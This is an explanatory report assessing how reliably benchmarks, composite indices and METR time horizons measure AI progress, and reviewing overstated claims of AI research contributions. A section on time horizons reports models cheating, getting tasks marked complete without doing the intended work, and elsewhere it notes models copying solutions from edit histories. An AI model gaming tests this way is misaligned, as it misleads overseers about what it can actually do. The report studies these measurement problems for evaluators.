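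METR's evidence on the rate of progress is much weaker. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. But the two measures showed progress at different times. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many more fixes passed the tests but few more were good enough to accept. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

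Mathematics has a similar divide. FrontierMath accepts only answers that a program can check, such as a whole number or a matrix. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares it with AIME, which also requires whole-number answers, and argues that such problems reward skills specific to that format. First Proof asks for proofs of ten problems that came up in mathematicians' research. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven basically right in June 2026. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) puts the best score at six and judges it below the standard of top mathematicians.

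That same week, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the two parts of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty and format, and the models that took First Proof may have been older. Still, someone who read only the FrontierMath scores would probably have expected more than six proofs out of ten.

METR itself gives the best reply to this objection. The models it tested had one attempt at each fix and no feedback, whereas human contributors revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. It does not dispute that benchmarks help to compare models. An artificial test can still be useful if its scores predict something else, as an eye chart predicts whether a person can read road signs. The ECI predicts METR's time horizons, but those come from tests too.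 The defenders mostly lack evidence that composite scores predict results outside testing, such as how many fixes a project accepts or how quickly a laboratory finishes its experiments.

### Broken questions and remembered answers

In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI audited three of the most widely cited benchmarks and found that the answer keys were often wrong. Most readers of a benchmark score assume that the key is right.

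| Benchmark | Items examined | How the auditors chose them | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 |
| FrontierMath | The whole set | AI-assisted review, followed by human review | 42% |

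*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faults are likely to be concentrated. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, though the other 362 tasks could contain more. At least six engineers reviewed each audited task. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

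OpenAI built the "Verified" set in 2024 to remove this sort of fault, and had three experts review each task. Epoch AI had reviewed the benchmark and described its error rate as relatively low, but now labels it "Flawed" on its page for *SWE-bench Verified*.

The maintainers METR consulted, however, found few signs that the tests were too strict. METR showed them a small sample of fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they would have accepted a fix for only one of those problems. This result differs from OpenAI's partly because a fix can be bad even when the test is unfair. METR's sample also came from only three projects and included fixes by weaker models, which fail on sound tasks too. OpenAI's audit is larger, but OpenAI had some interest in the result because Anthropic's models had led this benchmark for most of its history.

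Faulty tests make models look less capable than they are, but contamination has the opposite effect. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, which is hard to prevent when both are on the public web. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of these tasks, the model mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task did not, and correctly stated that the setting was in a later version of the software.

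OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. This proves they had seen part of the benchmark. It doesn't show how much this affected their scores, and OpenAI did not estimate the effect.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents overseen by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, independently audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of it unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's share, but OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass.

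The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the lower count of broken tasks, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of that 80.3% came from tasks OpenAI considered broken. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and copying could each account for some of these points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

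FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, which protects them from contamination but means fewer people can spot mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, leaving 338. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

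Scores rose for all models on the corrected version, but the ranking stayed much the same. The old scores were therefore fairly good for comparing models but poor measures of what any model could do. A chart that joined old scores to new ones would show a jump caused by the correction. The 40.7% that AI Digest's forecasters accurately predicted for the end of 2025 was a score on the uncorrected test.

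The FrontierMath result is the strongest answer to this objection. A fault that affects all models alike cancels out in comparisons between them, and test-makers can repair it. OpenAI adds that AI agents now make faults much easier to find. Yet SWE-bench Verified had been a standard measure for 18 months before the audit, and companies reported their progress on it throughout.

### The software around the model

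A model can't take most modern tests alone. A harness is the surrounding program that presents the task, carries out the model's actions and decides how much of its earlier work it can still see. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, shows how much this matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses, at different settings for how much the model reasons:

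| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the conversation when it grows too long. GPT-6 Astra did far better with the Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, and its best run with the Adapter also cost less.

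OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Standard harness had discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

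ARC Prize treats the two scores for GPT-6 Astra as measuring different things. The Standard score compares models under identical conditions. The Adapter score is closer to what a customer gets, since OpenAI's own products retain reasoning in the same way. Comparing one model's Adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how one such comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. It set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the Adapter harness against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement was still enormous, but it was 55 points rather than 92.

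Harnesses also change over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI significantly upgraded the harness it uses for SWE-bench Verified. Unless it also retests the older models, part of any rise in scores after that date is due to the new harness.

### Which errors averaging removes

Defenders of composite scores can accept much of this and still argue that the errors of forty benchmarks will average out. Independent errors do. Suppose each of 25 benchmarks misjudges a model by about 5 points in a random direction. The error of their average is then about 5 / √25, or 1 point, so an odd question or a lucky run on one test will hardly affect the result.

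Averaging more benchmarks does not reduce the errors they share. If test questions in the training data inflate every score by 3 points, the average will be 3 points too high whether it covers 25 benchmarks or 2,500. Constant inflation would cancel out in a comparison of two models, but this contamination probably grows, because each new model trains on more recent data, in which older public tests have had longer to spread. That growth would raise composite scores even if capability had not improved.

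Faulty questions can create the opposite error. If models can't honestly solve 16% of a test, their scores will level off near 84%, but the ECI's equation assumes that scores level off at 100%. The plateau will tend to show up in the fit as a slowdown in capability. If several benchmarks have this fault, they all bias the estimate in the same direction.

Score gains that come from a shared answer format are harder to detect. Four-fifths of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed score at least some answers by exact match. If developers train models to produce short answers that a program can check, scores rise on many benchmarks at once. The ECI counts whatever raises scores everywhere as capability, so it can't separate this skill from a broader one. Dropping benchmarks at random, as Ho and colleagues did to check their trend, would not reveal the problem, because the remaining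 benchmarks have the same format.

The bias toward tasks that are easy to check doesn't average out either, because adding more benchmarks of the usual kind only makes the estimate more precise for the work they already cover. Studies like METR's can cover some of what is missing, but they are slow. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by hand to cover five models and 19% of one benchmark, and the newest model was several months old when METR published the results.

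## Can outsiders check aggregate measures?

OpenAI and Epoch AI could audit SWE-bench and FrontierMath because they had the questions and answer keys. A composite score or a time horizon also depends on a statistical fit to the test results, which can be misleading even when every question is sound.

Outsiders can check an aggregate measure in three ways. They can apply the same formula to the published test results and see whether they get the same number. They can rerun the tests on the models. They can also check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices, such as a different set of benchmarks or a different way of dividing the record.

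These checks catch different mistakes. Someone who recalculated the ECI in early 2026 could have matched Epoch AI's figures and still missed the faults in FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the index. Rerunning every test behind a claim of acceleration could confirm every score, but the claim could still depend on where the analyst split the record into earlier and later periods.

### The public index

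The ECI is easy to recalculate. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to the code, and Epoch AI publishes the scores, their intervals and many of the underlying benchmark results. The index's Bayesian fit uses random draws, so results differ slightly between runs. To limit this variation, Epoch AI runs four separate sequences of draws and repeats the fit with more draws if the sequences don't agree closely.

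Rerunning the tests is harder. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on some benchmarks, and its results don't always match the published ones. In one case, Epoch AI got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, and attributed the difference from the published score to different test settings. It couldn't identify which settings, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt wording or how much randomness they allowed in the answers.

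Safety filters also complicate outside checks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions that its filters had flagged. Testers could count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded that the older model took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Counting those tasks as failures could lower the score by up to 8 points, but keeping the older model's answers means the score partly measures a different model. Outsiders couldn't test Claude Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

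The ECI also changes between editions. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that it may revisit its choice of the two models that define the scale. At launch, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 at its medium setting a score of 150. It later switched to using each model's best result across all settings, a change Aigazine also reported.

| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 138.8 (high setting) | 141.1 |
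| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 |

The GPT-5 nano figures come from two of Epoch AI's own tables, and the change of settings may explain part of the difference. ProPakistani reported the earlier scores for the other two models when Fable 5 took the lead. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, these revisions equal one to two months of progress.

Both leading models' scores rose by about the same amount, so Fable 5's lead barely changed. But comparing GPT-5.5 Pro's earlier 160 with Fable 5's later 162.5 gives a lead of 2.5 points, when the lead within either edition is about 1 point. Anyone using ECI scores to study a trend should therefore take them all from one edition.

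Because the code is public, critics can also drop benchmarks they distrust and rerun the fit. At launch, Epoch AI planned to let users choose their own set of benchmarks.

### Anthropic's private version

Outsiders can follow the method behind the AECI but can't recalculate its scores. Anthropic started from Epoch AI's code and combined public and internal results in one dataset. In April 2026, the dataset covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

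Other companies' models in the dataset mostly have public results, and only a few models and tests link those results to Anthropic's internal ones. If those links are slightly wrong, all the other companies' models could be scored too high or too low relative to Claude. This matters less for the slope ratio, which compares Anthropic's models only with one another, as long as Anthropic ran its older models on enough of the same internal tests.

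Claude Mythos Preview was also hard to place because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty in its scores by repeating the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. The resulting interval for Mythos Preview was wide.

These ranges are probably still too narrow. Any two of the random selections share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with entirely new tests. In the simplest case, where a score is a plain average of equally noisy benchmarks, results from random 80% subsets vary half as much as results from fresh sets of the full size. Anthropic describes no correction for this. The refits also can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as a slant towards skills that Anthropic is training its models to improve.

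Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty and says that a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

### Where to put the break

To measure acceleration, Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new company record and picks one of them as the breakpoint. It then fits one line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and takes the ratio of the two slopes.

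Suppose a company's best scores in five successive years are 100, 110, 120, 132 and 152. An analyst chooses one year as a breakpoint and fits one line to the scores up to that year and another to the scores from that year on, including the breakpoint year in both.

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second year | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| Third year | 10.0 | 16.0 | 1.6 |
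| Fourth year | 10.6 | 20.0 | 1.9 |

Every row uses the same scores, but the ratio is larger when the break is later. With a break in the fourth year, the second line has only two points, so its slope is the last gain. One unusually good model or one lucky measurement can therefore change the ratio a lot.

Anthropic got its range of 1.86 to 4.3 by placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. In the company's chart, a break at Claude Opus 4.5 gives a slope of 15.5 points a year before and 28.8 after. A break at Claude Opus 4.6 gives 15.7 before and 67.4 after. The earlier slope is almost the same, so nearly all the difference between the two ratios comes from the later slope.

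That slope of 67.4 comes from only two models, which Anthropic announced 61 days apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the slope would have been half as steep and the ratio about 2.1. Both figures depend so heavily on a launch date that they are weak evidence about how fast research is moving.

Anthropic did test other choices by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also repeated the fit for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it was released. Anthropic says the removals confirmed that the slope ratio was relatively stable, but it writes in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both could be true if the bend always appeared but its size changed. Anthropic gave no figures for these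 tests, so readers can't tell how large the variation was.

### How big was the Mythos Preview jump?

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the new model's system card, Anthropic fitted a single line to the AECI scores of its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the usual error.

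Opus 4.7 did not lower the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and only record-setting models count toward the ratio. This rule is sensible for tracking a company's best model, but after an exceptional model, ordinary ones can't reduce the ratio until one of them beats the record.

The result suggested that Mythos Preview might be a one-time jump. Some outsiders suspected that it was simply a larger model trained with more computing power, while Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers. Either cause could produce a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. But nine days was also far too short for Mythos Preview's own contributions to research to affect the next model.

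Outsiders had little to check the jump against. According to Anthropic, Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before the announcement, but its September table has no score for the model among the April releases. Naam said he used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, which made the jump look less impressive. At least one older score on his chart didn't match the public figure, so the conversion isn't very reliable.

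Later releases provide a better test. Epoch AI's September table includes nine successive Anthropic record-holders from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 14.0 points a year. The last column shows how far above that line later models are.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Public ECI | Points above the earlier line |
|---|---|---|---|
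| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 155.9 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 157.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 2.0 |

The public scores show the same pattern as the private ones, with two Opus models near the line followed by Fable 5 well above it. Fable 5 was about four months ahead of the line, which passes just below its 90% interval. Opus 5 may also have been ahead, but its interval includes the line.

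The slope ratio in these public scores is below the range of 1.86 to 4.3 that Anthropic reported. With a break at Opus 4.6, the ratio is about 1.2 for the models up to Fable 5. It rises to about 1.6 if Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are left out because Mythos Preview already outranked them. Including or excluding those two models is defensible. The lower ratios don't show that Anthropic was wrong, because the public data have no score for Mythos Preview and come from different tests.

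Some of Anthropic's rise also came from catching up with competitors. Between Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 and Fable 5's in June 2026, Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.5 points, while the best score from any company rose by 9.4. A company's trend can therefore bend upward much more sharply than the trend for the whole field.

METR's October 2026 assessment gives the best outside view of what happened next. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR found AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because this breakpoint comes before Opus 4.5, the later slope depends on many models rather than two. The estimated ratio was about 1.7 before Anthropic added its newest internal models.

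METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which counts against the idea that Anthropic had merely started training much larger models. With the later models included, a lasting change of pace is more likely than a single jump, and Anthropic came to the same view in November. But METR's estimate is close to the bottom of the range Anthropic reported in April, and nothing since then has supported a ratio near 4.

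METR saw far more than other outsiders could. Anthropic gave it internal benchmark scores, the AECI scores of unreleased models and some sample tasks with their marking guides. Anthropic staff answered questions, and METR conducted about 15 interviews. METR then wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material, but it couldn't publish that material. METR's review of the February risk report had already noted that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its internal monitoring for acceleration. Readers therefore have a second opinion on the AECI from an organisation with real access, but they can't check it themselves.

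### METR's time horizons

METR gives a model several attempts at each of its timed tasks, and the model usually succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. METR then fits a logistic curve like the ECI's, with task length in place of benchmark difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is the same step as from eight hours to sixteen.

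The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.41. The curve then predicts a 60% chance that the model succeeds at a task half as long as its 50% horizon, 40% at one twice as long, and about 33% at a 16-hour task.

Such a flat curve makes the horizon very sensitive to small errors. Near the middle, each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by only about 10 percentage points. If a few lucky runs raise a model's success rate on long tasks by 10 points, its estimated horizon roughly doubles.

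METR has too few very long tasks to reduce this error much. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

METR has also revised the measure twice. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the task suite. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and then estimated much faster progress. METR had previously estimated a doubling time of seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. The full title of *METR Time Horizons* gives the new rate as ten times a year. Some of this difference may reflect newer models rather than the new tasks, but it shows that the trend can change when METR changes the suite.

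METR publishes its analysis code and results, so outsiders can refit the curve with their own assumptions. They can't rerun the whole suite, because METR keeps many of its tasks private to avoid contamination. Being able to inspect the calculation is still valuable, because it can contain errors. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, and its time-horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, which was small compared with that model's uncertainty interval and equivalent to little more than a month of progress at the recent pace.

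By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's task suite to measure well. METR could say only that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that longer estimates were unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound like this isn't enough to tell whether the trend has changed.

Cheating also made successes hard to count. A model cheats when it gets a task marked as complete without doing the work the task was meant to test. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three time horizons, depending on how attempts in which the model cheated were treated, but METR didn't regard the figures as robust.

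A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. (These numbers are invented too, and the horizons use Opus 4.5's β of about 0.41.)

| Treatment of the 20 attempts | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 4 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 8 hours |
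| Count them as successes | 60% | 16 hours |

Counting cheating attempts as failures measures how often the model completes the work as intended. This may underestimate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if prevented from cheating. Leaving the attempts out means assuming that the model would have solved those tasks as often as the others, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. Counting them as successes means accepting a pass on a faulty test as evidence of skill. Outsiders who recalculated the horizon wouldn't discover this problem unless METR also said which attempts it had judged to be cheating.

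METR kept testing new models, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists it among the outside organisations that tested Fable 5.2 before its November release. But the main statistical evidence of acceleration in METR's October assessment was Anthropic's AECI, not METR's own time horizons.

### A ranking, a trend or a bend

A measure that ranks models well may still be too imprecise to show that the rate of progress has changed, because that requires accurate scores from before and after the change.

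| Measure | Ranking | Trend | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ECI | Good for models several points apart | Good over two years or more | Supports faster progress since 2024, but not an exact multiple |
| AECI | Fair among Claude models, weak against other companies' models | Good, if readers trust Anthropic and METR | Supports faster progress at Anthropic since late 2025, but not an exact multiple |
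| METR's time horizon | Good up to a few hours, poor among the newest models | Good up to 2025 | Supports faster progress since 2024, but can't settle whether progress sped up again in 2026 |

The evidence for a recent bend therefore comes mainly from the AECI, which outsiders can check least. The public index gives the bend some support, since Fable 5 was clearly above Anthropic's earlier trend, but the public scores point to a smaller change. Anthropic could publish a second slope ratio based only on public benchmarks, using the same models and breakpoints, without revealing its private tests. Outsiders could then see how much of the acceleration depends on tests they can't inspect.

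## Claims of AI progress that proved too strong

Outsiders can't recalculate a company's internal scores, so much of what they hear about AI progress comes from people close to the work, such as an engineer who feels faster with AI or an executive who announces that a model has made a discovery. Several prominent claims of this kind proved too strong when checked. In most of these cases the AI had done something useful, but less than people credited it with.

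### Predictions before language models

Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of AI who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 computers still could not do most jobs. James Lighthill, a British mathematician, reviewed AI research for the UK's Science Research Council in 1973 and found that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Programs that solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities they had to search grew very rapidly with the size of the problem. British funding for AI research fell sharply afterwards.

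In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Like Simon, he had seen machines do one demanding task well and drawn a conclusion about a whole occupation. Software did become good at finding abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals kept hiring them. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

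### Ten "unsolved" problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, lists on a website that marks each as solved or open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke credited GPT-5 with ten problems "listed as open" and with substantial progress on eleven more. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

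Bloom objected at once. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions, and Weil deleted his post.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had simply scraped answers off the internet. That undersells the result a little, since the model had found papers that the catalogue's maintainer had missed, but a literature search is different from new mathematics. Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate, but Weil mistakenly turned this statement about a website into a claim about what mathematicians had proved.

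Within a year, AI did solve open Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, one of the best known, with an 18-page proof. A later project rewrote the proof as 1.2 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Bloom estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved roughly three to five Erdős problems as significant as the 68 he chose for Epoch AI's benchmark.

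GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on that benchmark by solving two problems, proving one and disproving the other. It solved three more in extra attempts with larger budgets. These results have much better support than Weil's claim, because the problems really were unsolved and a program checked every proof.

The number of failed attempts also matters for judging such results. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, and 172 attempts on other problems failed. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, so a reader who saw only the successes might conclude that AI can settle an important conjecture for under $1,400. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive mathematical results, so readers usually can't compare the cost of the successes with the cost of all the attempts.

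Weil's claim was false when he made it, but a more modest version would have been true less than a year later. Showing that someone has overestimated what AI can do now therefore doesn't show that AI is far from being able to do it.

### Mythos Preview's early discoveries

Anthropic found a similar problem with credit inside the company when it looked into early reports that Claude Mythos Preview had made major research contributions. It concluded that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, it became less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic considered the full timeline.

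Anthropic did not say how many claims it had checked or how much each one shrank. It acknowledged that it followed up only positive claims, so this pattern could have appeared even if staff had no tendency to exaggerate. Suppose employees judge 100 contributions from a model, all of them moderate. They correctly call 60 moderate but call 20 major and 20 trivial, so they overestimate as often as they underestimate. If the company investigates only the 20 "major" contributions, it will find 20 overestimates and no underestimates.

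The follow-ups are therefore good evidence that first reports of AI discoveries are unreliable, but weak evidence that Anthropic's staff overrate AI in general.

### Research without a score to raise

Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview had rediscovered four of five insights in an unpublished problem, but cautioned that the task might have been especially easy for AI to automate. It had a clear goal, gave quick feedback and depended little on other people's code. Many demonstrations of automated research share these features because they let a program score the result. An agent that raises a known score doesn't have to choose the question or decide what evidence would answer it.

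In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no program could score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

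The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). They found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow.

The agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing set-ups and collected reviews from other AI tools by email. Their research judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

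These results count against claims that AI can already do research on its own, including some that rest on peer review. In 2025 the company Sakana announced that a paper written by its AI Scientist had passed peer review at a conference workshop. It was the only one of Sakana's three submissions to pass. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an acceptance is weak evidence of reliability, because a developer can submit many papers at little cost and report only the successes. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

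The study by Kirgis and colleagues has weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, reproduced nearly all the failures, but developers have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. If AI development consists mostly of raising scores that a program can measure, agents like these could speed it up considerably even if they never write a good paper.

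Before the runs, the researchers asked twelve collaborators for predictions, which proved about right on research judgement but too pessimistic on engineering. The median collaborator gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so most expected the rejections. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

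### Developers who felt faster

Many claims about AI's effect on research rest on workers' own estimates of how much it helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR compared such estimates with measured task times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

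The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tools they liked, or none.

| Forecast, belief or result | Effect of allowing AI on time per job |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
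| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A job that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it, but the developers would have thought it took 80. The jobs they expected to be long usually were, so they could judge time in general but misjudged the effect of AI.

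Screen recordings suggest why. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. Some said the work took less effort, which may have made it feel faster. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the reduced effort contributed to the slowdown.

The trial also shows how output measures can mislead. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected size of the job, when they could use AI, so a researcher who counted lines would probably have reported a large gain in productivity. Becker and colleagues avoided this mistake by having the developers define each job before the coin flip, then measuring how long it took to finish.

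The slowdown itself may not apply widely. Its 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%, the developers knew their large, mature projects very well, and the AI tools date from early 2025. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects where he thought AI might have helped more. This selection could have made AI look less useful than it was across his whole workload, but it doesn't explain the gap between what developers believed and what was measured, because both concerned tasks in the study.

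METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In it, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced time per job by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect at all. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the trial increasingly missed the people and jobs that AI helped most:

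- More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
- Between 30% and 50% said they had held back jobs that they didn't want to do without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a job if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those jobs.
- Some ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made it hard to say how long one job had taken.

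*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing people and jobs. It estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect, but the estimate depends on guesses about work that nobody observed.

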